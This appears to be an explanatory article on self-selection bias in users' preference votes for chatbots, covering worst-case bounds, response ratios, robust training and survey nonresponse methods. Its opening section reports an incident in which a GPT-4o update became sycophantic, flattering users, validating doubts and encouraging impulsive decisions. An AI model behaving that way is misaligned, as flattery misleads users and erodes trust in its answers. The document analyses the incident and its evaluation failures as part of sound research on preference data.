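On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

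The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

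Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares people's responses to two versions of a product. It judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side votes and usage patterns, and the results looked good. Most of its automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

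This case resembles the held-out votes because the same kind of clicks helped both to train the model and to approve it. If the users who clicked were unrepresentative, the test could have repeated the error instead of exposing it. Randomly assigning users to the two versions would make the groups comparable, but the users who clicked in each group would still have selected themselves.

Flattery could also have changed how often people clicked without changing how satisfied they were. Suppose that with either version, 70% of users are satisfied and 1% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. If the share of satisfied users who click thumbs up rises from 0.5% with the old version to 1% with the flattering one, the share of clicks that are positive rises from 54% to 70%.

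OpenAI did not report any comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't, so this explanation is untested. A simpler explanation is that most people reward flattery, in which case the result would have been just as favourable if everyone had clicked. The usage patterns offer some evidence for this, since they can include people who never click. But OpenAI did not publish them separately, so it is unclear how favourable they were.

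The remedy depends on which explanation is true. If the clicks were unrepresentative, asking a random sample of users could have revealed the problem. If most people enjoy flattery in the moment, a better sample would not have helped, and OpenAI would have to train for something other than immediate approval.

Some of the changes OpenAI announced would help in either case. It said it would add evaluations for sycophancy and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even if user tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could give feedback before a release. These users could spot problems that OpenAI's own testers miss, but they too would have chosen to respond.

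## Bounds on the true preference

The votes aren't enough to determine the true preference, but they do rule out some possibilities. In the running example, A's true share can't be zero, because A received 5,800 votes. Partial identification is economists' term for finding every answer that fits both the data and a stated assumption. A stronger assumption narrows the range of answers but is more likely to be false.

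### The worst case

Suppose first that the company assumes nothing about the 990,000 silent cases. If every one of those people prefers B, A's share of the million is

5,800 / 1,000,000 = 0.6%.

If every one of them prefers A, it is

(5,800 + 990,000) / 1,000,000 = 99.6%.

These are worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski began to study formally in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the distance between them equals the fraction of answers that are missing, here 99 percentage points. The bounds hold whatever led people to vote or stay silent, provided that the recorded votes are honest. Narrowing them requires a further assumption, because any share between them could result from some combination of preferences among the people who did not vote.

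At chatbot response rates, the bounds rule out almost nothing. Even if all 10,000 votes had gone to A, the share of all users who prefer A could be anywhere from 1% to 100%. With 58% of the votes for A, the lower bound would exceed 50% only if more than 86% of users voted.

Political polls have the same problem. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. When Dominitz and Manski also allowed for the largest possible bias from people who did not respond, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Neither a larger sample with the same response rate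 nor weighting by age or education would have changed that margin.

Results like this have discouraged statisticians before. William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful.

### Limiting the response ratio

One way to narrow the bounds is to assume limits on the preferences of people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski suggest that since about two thirds of American voters are partisans, split evenly between the parties, Trump's share among nonrespondents might reasonably lie between 30% and 70%. That assumption cuts the margin of error from 49.3 points to 19.7. But if only 1% of a chatbot's users respond, a company that assumes 30% to 70% for the rest will get about 30% to 70% for all users, because nearly all of them are nonrespondents.

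A limit on the response ratio k is easier to argue about, because it concerns how people behave and not what they prefer. Selection multiplies the true odds by k, as an earlier section showed, so

true odds = observed odds / k.

The observed odds in favour of A are 5,800/4,200, or 1.38. If people who prefer A are twice as likely to vote, the true odds are 0.69, a share of 41%. If they are half as likely, the true odds are 2.76, a share of 73%. A company that assumes k is between 1/2 and 2 can conclude that A's true share is between 41% and 73%.

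| Assumed range of k | Range of A's true share |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 58% |
| 1/1.2 to 1.2 | 54% to 62% |
| 1/1.5 to 1.5 | 48% to 67% |
| 1/2 to 2 | 41% to 73% |
| 1/3 to 3 | 32% to 81% |
| 1/9 to 9 | 13% to 93% |

These ranges leave out the one-point margin for chance.

*Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) describes a closely related method from survey statistics, proposed by Aronow and Lee in 2013, that limits the ratio between the largest and smallest chances any person has of entering the sample. For a choice between two answers, it gives the same intervals as the table. Its assumption is stronger, however, because some users never vote, so the ratio between individual chances can be infinite. A limit on k restricts only the average rates of the two groups, and k can still be close to 1 if people who never vote are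 equally common in both.

Miratrix and colleagues applied the method to 847 Aymara students who took a Chilean university entrance test in mathematics. Their average score was 502. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take the test, the average for all Aymara students could be anywhere from 410 to 591. Assuming that scores are distributed symmetrically narrowed this range to 426–578. Votes for A or B take only two values, so a similar assumption about the shape of their distribution can't narrow the range.

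### The tipping point

The majority for A disappears when k reaches 1.38, because the true odds are then 1. This value is the tipping point, and for any pair of answers it equals the winner's votes divided by the loser's. A 52% win has a tipping point of 1.08, a 75% win has one of 3, and a 90% win has one of 9.

In the running example, a company could report that A received 58% of 10,000 votes, with votes cast on 1% of the comparisons shown and a margin of error of one percentage point from chance alone. It could add that A would lose its majority if people who prefer A were more than 1.38 times as likely to vote as people who prefer B. A more cautious company would start from 57%, the lower end of the margin, which gives a tipping point of 1.33. This adjustment matters more in small samples. With 58 votes out of 100, the tipping point is still 1.38, but chance alone could account for the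 lead.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) applies a similar calculation to AI leaderboards, where a developer may test many private versions of a model and submit only the one with the highest score. The paper calculates how many hidden versions a published lead could withstand, and presents the answer as a curve because it depends on how similar the versions are. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models on one leaderboard, 391 were too small to count as evidence even if no versions had been hidden. The paper studies the selection of models rather than voters, but a preference report should also start by checking whether chance could explain its result.

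A tipping point is useful only if someone then judges whether k could be that large. One way to do this is to work out what would have to happen. Suppose some people who prefer the short answer B leave before the voting buttons appear, and the two groups otherwise vote at the same rate. If everyone who prefers A stays, about 28% of those who prefer B would have to leave early to erase A's majority. The company can't see who prefers B, but it can see how many people leave early. If only 10% of all users do, then A's share is at least 0.9 × 58% = 52%, even if everyone who leaves prefers B. Early exits alone therefore couldn't erase A's majority, though people who see the buttons could still differ in how willing they are to click.

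Another approach is to compare the tipping point with ratios reported elsewhere. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) of Cisco assume that dissatisfied users are typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely to leave feedback as satisfied ones. They present this range as general knowledge among people who run such products, not as a measurement. The rough estimate of three for BlenderBot 3 falls within it. Both figures concern thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a single answer, where an annoyed user has a reason to click that a contented one lacks. In a side-by-side vote, both groups have a winner to reward, so the ratio may well be smaller. Even so, a tipping point of 1.38 is low enough that the 58% win needs further evidence, whereas a 90% win would be much easier to defend.

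### Is the limit arbitrary?

The votes don't show whether the limit on k should be 1.2, 2 or 9, so somebody has to choose it. A company that reports 58% with a one-point margin has also chosen a limit, because it has assumed that k is exactly 1, usually without saying so. Manski argues that such assumptions are rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, and that people make them because readers reward definite answers. Allowing k to range from 1/2 to 2 replaces the unstated assumption with a weaker, stated one that others can dispute.

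Studies of cause and effect involve the same kind of choice. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a model that limits how far unrecorded factors can shift the odds that a person receives a treatment. Policymakers set that limit according to their prior beliefs.

The objection is still partly right, because a company that wants A to win could choose a limit of 1.3 and keep the majority, while a critic could choose 1.5 and remove it. Fixing the limit before counting the votes would prevent this, and showing several limits, as in the table, makes it easier to spot. Reporting the tipping point avoids having to choose a limit, but readers must then judge how plausible that tipping point is.

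Statistical models that correct for selection have the same problem. For each topic, Morandi and Viswanathan have only two counts, the number of responses and the number of positive ones, but they need to estimate three quantities: the share of satisfied users and the response rates of satisfied and unsatisfied users. In a simulation that used AI ratings in place of users' satisfaction, the true share was 62%, while the estimate from raw feedback was 26%. Their model, which assumed a ratio between the two response rates centred on 2.5, estimated 55%. Versions without informative assumptions about response rates were off by 22 to 33 percentage points.

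However, when the simulated satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the same assumption made the model's estimate less accurate than the raw feedback. The estimate was off by 12.5 points, and the raw feedback by 2.5. Morandi and Viswanathan say that any company can determine the ratio of the two groups' response rates from its own feedback, by comparing how often it receives thumbs down and thumbs up. But that comparison also depends on how many users are dissatisfied, which is what the model is meant to estimate.

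### Other assumptions that narrow the bounds

A company may be confident about the direction of selection without knowing its size. If it believes that people who prefer A are at least as likely to vote as people who prefer B, then k is at least 1 and 58% is an upper limit on A's true share. If k is also at most 2, A's share is between 41% and 58%. Dominitz and Manski give a political example in which supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to answer polls. If nonrespondents were up to 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, the best single estimate of his support would fall from 54.4% to 49.5%.

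The assumed direction may be wrong. People who prefer a short answer may leave early, which raises k, but they may also find the long answer irritating and vote to complain, which lowers it. If the second effect is stronger and k is 0.8, A's true share is 63%, outside the interval. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) combines census averages with weaker assumptions of this kind, for example about whether a recorded characteristic makes people more or less likely to take part.

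An instrumental variable, which affects whether people vote but not what they prefer, can also narrow the bounds. In Manski's example, three clinicians' patients have the same chance of survival. Missing data leave that chance between 40% and 70% for the first clinician's patients, between 20% and 60% for the second's, and between 50% and 100% for the third's. Only values from 50% to 60% fit all three ranges.

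For a chatbot, the variable might be the user's device. Suppose the voting buttons are easier to see on a computer than on a phone, and A gets 58% of the votes from computers and 40% of those from phones. With k between 1/2 and 2 on each device, A's true share is 41% to 73% on computers and 25% to 57% on phones. If preference doesn't depend on device, A's true share is the same on both, so it must lie where the intervals overlap, between 41% and 57%.

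But phone users may like short answers because their screens are small. Suppose A's true share is 65% on computers and 30% on phones, and phones account for 80% of use. The overall share is then 37%, which is below the interval even though both limits on k are correct. The mistake is sometimes visible in the data. If A had received only 20% of the phone votes, the phone interval would have run from 11% to 33% and wouldn't have overlapped with the computer interval. That would mean either that preferences differ by device or that k lies outside its limits.

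*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. For the running example, that gives:

| Assumption | Range of A's true share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% to 99.6% |
| k between 1/2 and 2 | 41% to 73% |
| k between 1 and 2 | 41% to 58% |
| k exactly 1 | 58% |

The company still has to release one version. Manski favours a rule called minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The loss here is the number of points by which the rejected version is more popular than the released one. With k between 1/2 and 2, the largest possible loss is 18 points from releasing A and 47 from releasing B, so the rule picks A even though its majority is in doubt. With k between 1 and 2, the largest possible loss is still 18 points for A but only 16 for B, so the rule picks B even though it lost the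 vote.

### Score differences and rankings

Selection adds log k to the score difference a reward model learns. If k is between 1/K and K, the true difference is within log K of the learned one. In the running example, the learned difference is 0.32. With K at 2, log K is 0.69, so the true difference is between −0.37 and 1.02.

The sign of a difference is secure when the difference is larger than log K in size, that is, when the winner has more than K/(K + 1) of the votes. This threshold is two thirds when K is 2 and three quarters when K is 3. A developer could count how many pairs in its data pass this test. Comparisons between successive versions of one chatbot could often fail it.

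With several answers, whether a lead is secure also depends on which answers people compared directly. Suppose people compared A with B and B with C, and A's score is 0.8 above B's and B's is 0.5 above C's. With K at 2, the error in a direct comparison is at most log 2, or 0.69, so A's lead over B is secure but B's lead over C is not. A's lead over C is 1.3, which is secure if people also compared those two directly. If the developer inferred it from the other two comparisons, their errors can add up to 1.39, which is enough to reverse it. The whole ranking is secure when each answer leads the next by more than log K in a direct comparison, assuming that the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

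The errors can cancel out. If the only distortion is a bonus for warm answers, and A and C are equally warm, the bonus raises one of the two intermediate differences by as much as it lowers the other, so the inferred difference between A and C is correct.

These limits are not guaranteed to hold for answers that nobody has voted on. Suppose a reward model trains on pairs in which one answer has a single emoji and the other has none, and it learns an unjustified bonus of 0.32 for the emoji. If it adds the same bonus for each further emoji, an answer with five gets a total of 1.6, even though k never exceeded 1.38 in the data.

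### Training for the worst case

A developer can define a set of possible preferences around the recorded votes and train the model to do as well as it can under the least favourable of them, instead of trusting the votes themselves. Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimization. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) take a similar approach to rewards in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They collect all the reward functions that fit the feedback and judge a decision by how it does under the least favourable one.

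If the set were exactly the interval of plus or minus log K, training with the usual loss would move each learned difference towards zero by log K, stopping at zero. With K at 2, the model would treat an answer with 80% of the votes as having 67%, and would score the two answers in the running example equally. This makes the model more cautious, but it can't restore a preference that selection has reversed. In the earlier example about warmth, more people preferred the plain answer but it got only 47% of the votes, so the model would score the two answers equally instead of favouring the plain one.

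Published methods use other sets, mostly to handle changes between training and use. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a different mix of prompts. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) allow the whole distribution of prompts, answers and votes to change, with a limit on its total distance from the training data. They have in mind a model trained on one population and used by another. A large enough set would also include the true preferences behind a selected sample, but because they do not model who votes, a developer could not use k to choose its size.

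Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to a limit on k. They take the prompts and answers as given and let only the preference share for each pair vary. If q is the recorded share, the worst case lies √(ρq(1 − q)) away from it, where ρ controls how far the share can vary. For a recorded share of 58%, a ρ of about 0.12 would put the worst case at 41%, the share that a response ratio of 2 implies. But if a pair has only one vote, q is 0 or 1, the distance is zero, and the method becomes ordinary Direct Preference Optimization. A company whose users each see a different pair of answers would therefore get no protection unless it moved q away from 0 and 1 by an amount of its own choosing.

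*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) defines the most detailed sets, with separate limits on changes in the mix of groups, the prompts and the votes. In tests on two small models with simulated changes of each kind, its method had the highest average accuracy. Only the limit on votes could cover hidden selection, since people who prefer A may vote more often within every group and on every prompt. When Jian and Yang trained models for a public leaderboard, they set this limit at 5% or less. In the running example, a 5% limit would allow training to count 290 of A's 5,800 votes as votes for B, lowering A's share from 58% to 55%. A response ratio of 2 would lower it to 41%, so their limit suits occasional labeling mistakes better than a strong skew in who votes.

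These methods all work on data the developer already has. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that developers should change how they collect preferences and deliberately vary the hidden factors, instead of accepting whatever prompts and votes arrive.

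## Survey indices of hidden selection

A limit on the response ratio k doesn't use what a company knows about the users who didn't vote. The company's logs may record what these users asked, which answers they saw and what they did next. If those details help to predict which answer people prefer, they also give some indication of which way the votes are biased. Statisticians have used this idea to build an index that estimates how large the bias would be under a stated assumption about why people respond, though it can't prove that hidden selection is present.

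The underlying method comes from *Proxy Pattern-Mixture Analysis for Survey Nonresponse* (Andridge and Little, 2011). A pattern-mixture model describes respondents and nonrespondents separately, then combines the two descriptions, weighted by the size of each group. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of correction methods, cites this method as one of the few that allow selection to depend on the answer itself.

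### How the index works

Suppose first that users are asked to rate an answer from 1 to 10 and only some do. An analyst uses the respondents' data to predict each rating from auxiliary variables, such as a user's country and how often they visit. The predicted rating is the proxy. Its correlation with the actual ratings, r, measures how well it predicts them.

The analyst then compares the proxy's average among respondents with its average in the target population. The population averages of the auxiliary variables are enough to calculate the proxy's population average, so the analyst doesn't need individual records for nonrespondents. The difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the proxy's shift, d. If d is 0.2, the respondents are the kind of people who tend to give higher ratings.

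How far the actual ratings are off depends on why people responded. The method assumes that the chance of responding depends on a weighted sum,

(1 − φ) × proxy + φ × rating,

with both quantities in standard deviations. The analyst chooses φ (phi), a number from 0 to 1.

If φ is 0, response depends only on the proxy, so the ratings are missing at random. Respondents and nonrespondents with the same predicted rating then have the same average rating, and a shift of d in the proxy implies a shift of r × d in the ratings. If φ is 1, response depends only on the rating itself. The proxy shifts only because it is correlated with the rating, and it shifts r times as far, so the ratings must have shifted by d/r.

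For values in between, the rating and the proxy each shift in proportion to their covariance with the weighted sum. That covariance is φ + (1 − φ)r for the rating and φr + (1 − φ) for the proxy, so

estimated bias = [φ + (1 − φ)r] / [φr + (1 − φ)] × d.

This is the standardized measure of unadjusted bias, in standard deviations of the rating. It assumes that ratings and proxy follow bell curves in both groups. With a shift of 0.2, it gives:

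| Correlation r | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |

With r at 0.1, the bias could range from negligible to 2 standard deviations. Andridge (2022) warns in *New Measures for Assessing Non-Ignorable Selection Bias in Non-Probability Samples* that the value at φ = 1 is unstable when the proxy predicts poorly. The middle column is also less informative than it looks, because at φ = 0.5 the fraction in the formula equals 1 for any r, so a nearly useless proxy produces the same value as a good one.

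Weighting the respondents by the same auxiliary variables would remove the bias at φ = 0, so that bias isn't hidden selection. Subtracting it leaves 0.12 standard deviations at φ = 0.5 and 0.42 at φ = 1, with r at 0.4. *A Simulation Study of Diagnostics for Selection Bias* (Boonstra, Little and colleagues, 2021) evaluates a companion index for this remainder.

### The version for votes

A vote takes only two values, so the version for proportions assumes that each person has an underlying strength of preference, positive for those who prefer A and negative for those who prefer B, and that these strengths follow a bell curve. The analyst sees only the sign. In this version, the proxy predicts the strength, and r is the estimated correlation between the two, known as the biserial correlation.

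In the running example, 58% of voters prefer A. Their average strength is therefore 0.20 standard deviations, since 58% of a bell curve centred on 0.20 lies above zero. To estimate the average for silent users, the analyst subtracts c × d, where c is the fraction from the formula above and d is now the gap between voters and silent users. A's share of the whole population is then

f × Φ(m) + (1 − f) × Φ(m − c × d),

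where f is the fraction who voted, m is the voters' average strength, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The full formula also allows the proxy to be more spread out in one group than in the other.

With d at 0.2 and r at 0.4, the average strength among silent users is 0.12 at φ = 0, zero at φ = 0.5 and −0.30 at φ = 1. These values correspond to 55%, 50% and 38% of silent users preferring A. The overall percentages are the same because only 1% of users voted.

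| Correlation r | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 52% | 50% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 50% | 4% |

The choice of φ hardly matters when the proxy is strong, but when it is weak, the lower end of the range approaches the worst-case bound of 0.6%. The upper end never rises above 58% because the method can move the estimate only in the direction that the proxy's shift indicates. If the proxy shifts the wrong way, the correction makes the estimate worse.

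### Tests against known answers

Boonstra and colleagues also tested the index for means in the simulation discussed earlier for response propensities, with 2,000 datasets for each of 216 scenarios. When an auxiliary variable had a correlation of 0.75 with the outcome, the index had a rank correlation of between 0.63 and 0.74 with the true bias in every scenario they tabulated. The rank correlation for the coefficient of variation of the propensities ranged from −0.72 to 0.76, and an analyst with real data wouldn't know what value to expect. When φ matched the value built into the simulation, the index typically equalled the true bias. But the team included the index's designers, and most of their scenarios satisfied its assumptions.

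The results are weaker on real data. Andridge reports a test that treated respondents to an American family survey as the whole population and the smartphone users among them as the sample. For estimates with r above 0.4, the range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 contained the true bias in 9 of 12 cases. For estimates with a weaker proxy, it did so in only 5 of 16, even though weak proxies give wider ranges. Perhaps weak proxies more often shift in the wrong direction. Among 16 proportions, the version for proportions contained the true bias in 10 cases and the version for means in 8. About 80% of the population had smartphones, so this test was also much easier than one with a 1% response rate.

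Vaccination surveys provide a harsher test. Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias*, studied the American version of the Facebook survey described earlier and a Census Bureau survey with response rates of 7% to 8%. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey overestimated it by 14. Andridge built a proxy for vaccination from age, gender, education, race and ethnicity. Its correlation with vaccination was about 0.25 in January, when few people could get a vaccine, and later rose to just over 0.5.

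The index's 95% ranges, which treated every value of φ as equally likely, contained the official figure in every period. The surveys' own margins of error contained it only twice. With φ set to 0.5, the estimate for the Facebook survey was close to the truth throughout. The estimate for the Census Bureau survey overcorrected in the early months but was accurate in the last two rounds, when the bias was largest. This is the index's most impressive result, but successive rounds of the same survey on the same question are not independent tests. Andridge also estimated how many adults were reluctant to be vaccinated, for which no official figure exists. The surveys appeared to understate reluctance by about 7 and 9 points, with ranges 30 and 40 points wide.

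*Evaluating Pre-Election Polling Estimates Using a New Measure of Non-Ignorable Selection Bias* (West, 2022) compares the index with ordinary weighting on nine American state polls from 2020 and nine British polls from 2015. Each poll had a weighted estimate and two estimates from the index, one with a proxy built only from demographics and one that added political variables such as party identification. An index estimate removed the most bias in 11 polls, and weighting did so in 7. These counts don't show that the index outperforms weighting, because the index had two estimates per poll and would win 12 of 18 on average if all three methods were equally good.

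The index did better on a measure that also accounts for each estimate's uncertainty. The version with political variables did best in 8 polls, weighting and the raw figures in 4 each, and the version with only demographics in 2. West adds that when weighting did best, the index usually gave similar results, so using it did little harm.

*Applying Non-ignorable Missing Data Methods to U.S. Election Polling Data* (Andridge, 2022) gives more detail on seven of the American polls. Party identification and political ideology helped produce very strong proxies, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.86. The index correctly indicated that polls in Minnesota and Wisconsin understated Donald Trump's support, but it missed the same bias in Pennsylvania. Even a strong proxy needs an accurate population average for comparison, and nobody has a register of likely voters with their political views. Andridge used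 a large survey of voters that became available only after the election, so a pollster couldn't have made the same correction in time.

### Where the index fails

Hammon and Zinn, who did not help to design the index, checked it by pooling four rounds of a German social survey and treating 10,963 respondents as the whole population. Their artificial sample was the 3,381 people who used the internet privately and had a strong interest in politics. They predicted ten yes-or-no characteristics from eight auxiliary variables, including age, education and employment. The range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 contained the true bias for eight of the ten. The table gives five of the results, with biases in percentage points.

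| Characteristic | r | True bias | Index at φ = 0.5 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net monthly income above €1,500 | 0.74 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 11.8 to 21.5 |
| Voted in last federal election | 0.41 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 1.9 to 19.3 |
| Good personal economic situation | 0.38 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 4.4 to 32.5 |
| Catholic | 0.47 | −2.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.4 |
| Has children | 0.71 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.0 |

The index had the wrong sign for Catholics and parents. Hammon and Zinn found that in both cases the proxy and the characteristic had opposite effects on who was in the sample. The method assumes this cannot happen, because it gives neither the proxy nor the characteristic a negative weight in the sum that determines response.

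The proxy for having children also shifted by only 0.003 standard deviations. A strong proxy that barely shifts produces a narrow range near zero, which looks like good evidence of no bias. The errors here were small, but the index would have looked just as reassuring if they had been large.

Hammon and Zinn conclude that the index needs a proxy with at least a moderate correlation with the outcome. The index's designers suggest a minimum of 0.3 or 0.4. The proxy's average should also differ noticeably between the sample and the rest of the population, and the analyst needs an exact definition of the target population and good data on its auxiliary variables. Analysts can check all of this to some extent, but they can't check whether the outcome and the proxy push selection in the same direction without the missing answers.

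Hammon and Zinn then applied the index to a real self-selected sample from a German company that places political questions in online articles. For one question, the respondents were 72% male and had an average age of 66. More than half were very worried about immigration, compared with 10% in a large household survey. Standard demographic variables produced correlations of only about 0.15 with the answers, so they added people's worries about immigration and their own finances. The proxies still differed so much between the sample and the population that the ranges were very wide. Nobody knows the true answers, so this application couldn't show whether the index improved the estimates.

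### Chatbot logs as auxiliary variables

These tests all concern surveys. The application to chatbot votes below is an illustration with invented numbers.

A chatbot company has some advantages over a pollster. It knows exactly how many comparisons it showed and has individual logs for users who didn't respond, so it doesn't need an outside survey that asked the same questions. But if its target population includes people who never use the chatbot, the logs have no data on them.

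The company still has to find variables that predict preferences. Country, device and kind of prompt are easy to record, but they may predict preferences as weakly as demographics did for the German political questions. Users' behavior after seeing the two answers may be more informative. In the 50% world from earlier sections, many users who prefer the short answer B copy what they need and leave before voting. Suppose 10% of voters copied text from B, compared with 25% of all users. If the voters who copied from B mostly voted for B, a proxy that includes copying would predict less support for A among silent users than among voters. That would suggest the company's 58% is too high, even if voters and silent users came from the same countries and asked the same kinds of questions.

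Copying is only a rough guide to preference, but the company can measure how well copying predicts votes among the people who voted. A low correlation would widen the range.

### A reward model as the proxy

A reward model may be a more convenient proxy, because it can score both answers in every comparison, whether or not anyone voted. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 0.36 on average in comparisons with a vote and by 0.20 in those without one, and the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.8. The shift is then (0.36 − 0.20)/0.8 = 0.2. If the score difference has a correlation of 0.4 with strength of preference, A's true share is between 38% and 55%, as in the middle row of the table for votes.

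The company should measure that correlation on votes it did not use for training. A reward model that has memorized its training votes would appear to predict preferences better than it does, which would make the range too narrow. For the same reason, Hammon and Zinn used cross-validation, repeatedly predicting the answers of people left out of the fit.

Testing the model on fresh votes doesn't remove the selection bias it learned, which adds 0.32 to A's advantage in the 50% world. The model adds this amount whether or not a comparison has a vote, so the error cancels when the company subtracts one group's average from the other's. A biased proxy can therefore still be useful, but the difference between the averages can't reveal a bias common to both groups.

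Some trace of the selection may remain if the reward model can identify comparisons that A wins easily. The votes will include slightly more of these comparisons, because people who prefer A vote more often. With a correlation of 0.4, the proxy would shift by about 0.05 standard deviations. The index would then put A's share at 57% for φ = 0, 56% for φ = 0.5 and 53% for φ = 1.

All three estimates move toward the true 50%, but none reaches it. Even φ = 1 falls short, although response in this example depends entirely on preference. This is because the bell curves imply that the chance of voting changes gradually with the strength of a person's preference, whereas here someone who barely prefers A is as likely to vote as someone who strongly prefers it. The range from φ = 0 to φ = 1 is therefore not a guaranteed bound, unlike the worst-case range.

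Selection can also distort the measured correlation between a proxy and users' preferences. In the earlier example about warmth, a reward model that ranked the warm answer higher agreed with 53% of held-out votes but only 45% of all users. If the company used that ranking as a proxy, it would find a weak positive correlation with the votes, even though the correlation with all users' preferences was negative.

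Corrections could go the wrong way here too, as they did in the German data. If A does best on code but programmers rarely vote, the proxy's average would be lower among voters than among silent users. With a shift of −0.1 and a correlation of 0.4, the index would raise the estimate of A's share from 58% to between 60% and 67%. But if people who prefer A vote more often on every kind of prompt, the true share could be well below 58%.

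As a precaution, the company can build a second proxy from other people's judgments, for example with a reward model trained on paid raters' votes. Those votes have their own selection problems, but probably different ones. If the two proxies shift in opposite directions, the company has good reason not to rely on either correction.

A developer may care less about A's overall share than about what the reward model has learned, such as how much length raises its scores. *Measures of Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (West, Little and colleagues, 2020) extends the index to the coefficients of a linear regression, and later work covers probit regression. The extension requires auxiliary variables that help predict the outcome even after accounting for the regression's inputs. Copying might do this, but a reward model's scores usually can't, because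 they come from the same prompt and answers as those inputs. The extension also doesn't cover a reward model built on a large language model, so a developer would have to apply it to a simpler model with a few measured features, such as length and warmth.

### Choosing φ

The votes contain no information about φ. The index's designers suggest 0.5 when someone needs a single estimate, because that value minimizes the largest possible error in φ. This is a sensible rule, but it isn't evidence that φ is near 0.5. Treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as Andridge did for the vaccination surveys, is also an assumption.

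The meaning of φ changes with the proxy. If the company adds copying to a proxy that contained only country and device, the new proxy captures more of the reasons people vote, and the φ that describes the same users will usually change. The company therefore can't simply reuse a value that worked for vaccination on chatbot votes. It may help to translate the results into response ratios, which describe behaviour directly. For a shift of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.4, moving φ from 0 to 1 is equivalent to raising k from about 1.1 to 2.2. If the company thinks k could be 3, or that people who prefer B might be more likely to vote, a range of 0 to 1 for φ is too narrow.

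Researchers can sometimes correct for hidden selection using past errors instead of a guess. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that a poll for the 2024 American presidential election underrepresented Trump's supporters, as polls had in 2016, even after matching its sample to the distribution of voters. A correction based on data defect correlations from earlier elections halved the typical error. A chatbot company has no election result from which to calculate such correlations, so it would have to seek out the preferences of people missing from its data. Boonstra and colleagues suggest following up a small sample of nonrespondents, which could provide the evidence about φ that the original data lack.

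## Collecting extra data to expose hidden selection

A company can learn about users who don't vote by asking some of them what they think, or by changing who votes and checking whether the result changes. Survey researchers have tried several such designs and checked some against official records. The chatbot examples below apply these designs to invented numbers.

### Following up a random sample of silent users

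In the running example, 990,000 of the million comparisons received no vote. Suppose the company draws 1,000 of these at random, shows each user the two answers again and asks which is better. It gets 600 replies, and 45% of them favour A. If the 400 people who still don't reply have similar preferences, A's share of the whole million is

0.01 × 58% + 0.99 × 45% = 45%.

A won the vote, but most users prefer B. Both figures can be right only if people who prefer A voted about 1.7 times as often as people who prefer B, so the company can also use the follow-up to estimate the response ratio k.

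The margin of error is about 4 points, and nearly all of it comes from the 600 follow-up replies. Doubling the number of replies would cut the margin to under 3 points, while doubling the 10,000 votes would hardly change it, because the votes have a weight of only 1% in the combined estimate.

The design goes back to a 1946 article, reprinted in part as Hansen and Hurwitz (2004), *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. It shows how many questionnaires to mail and how many nonrespondents to interview in person to reach a required precision at the lowest cost. Statistical agencies still use versions of the design. *Subsampling for Non-response Follow-up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample.

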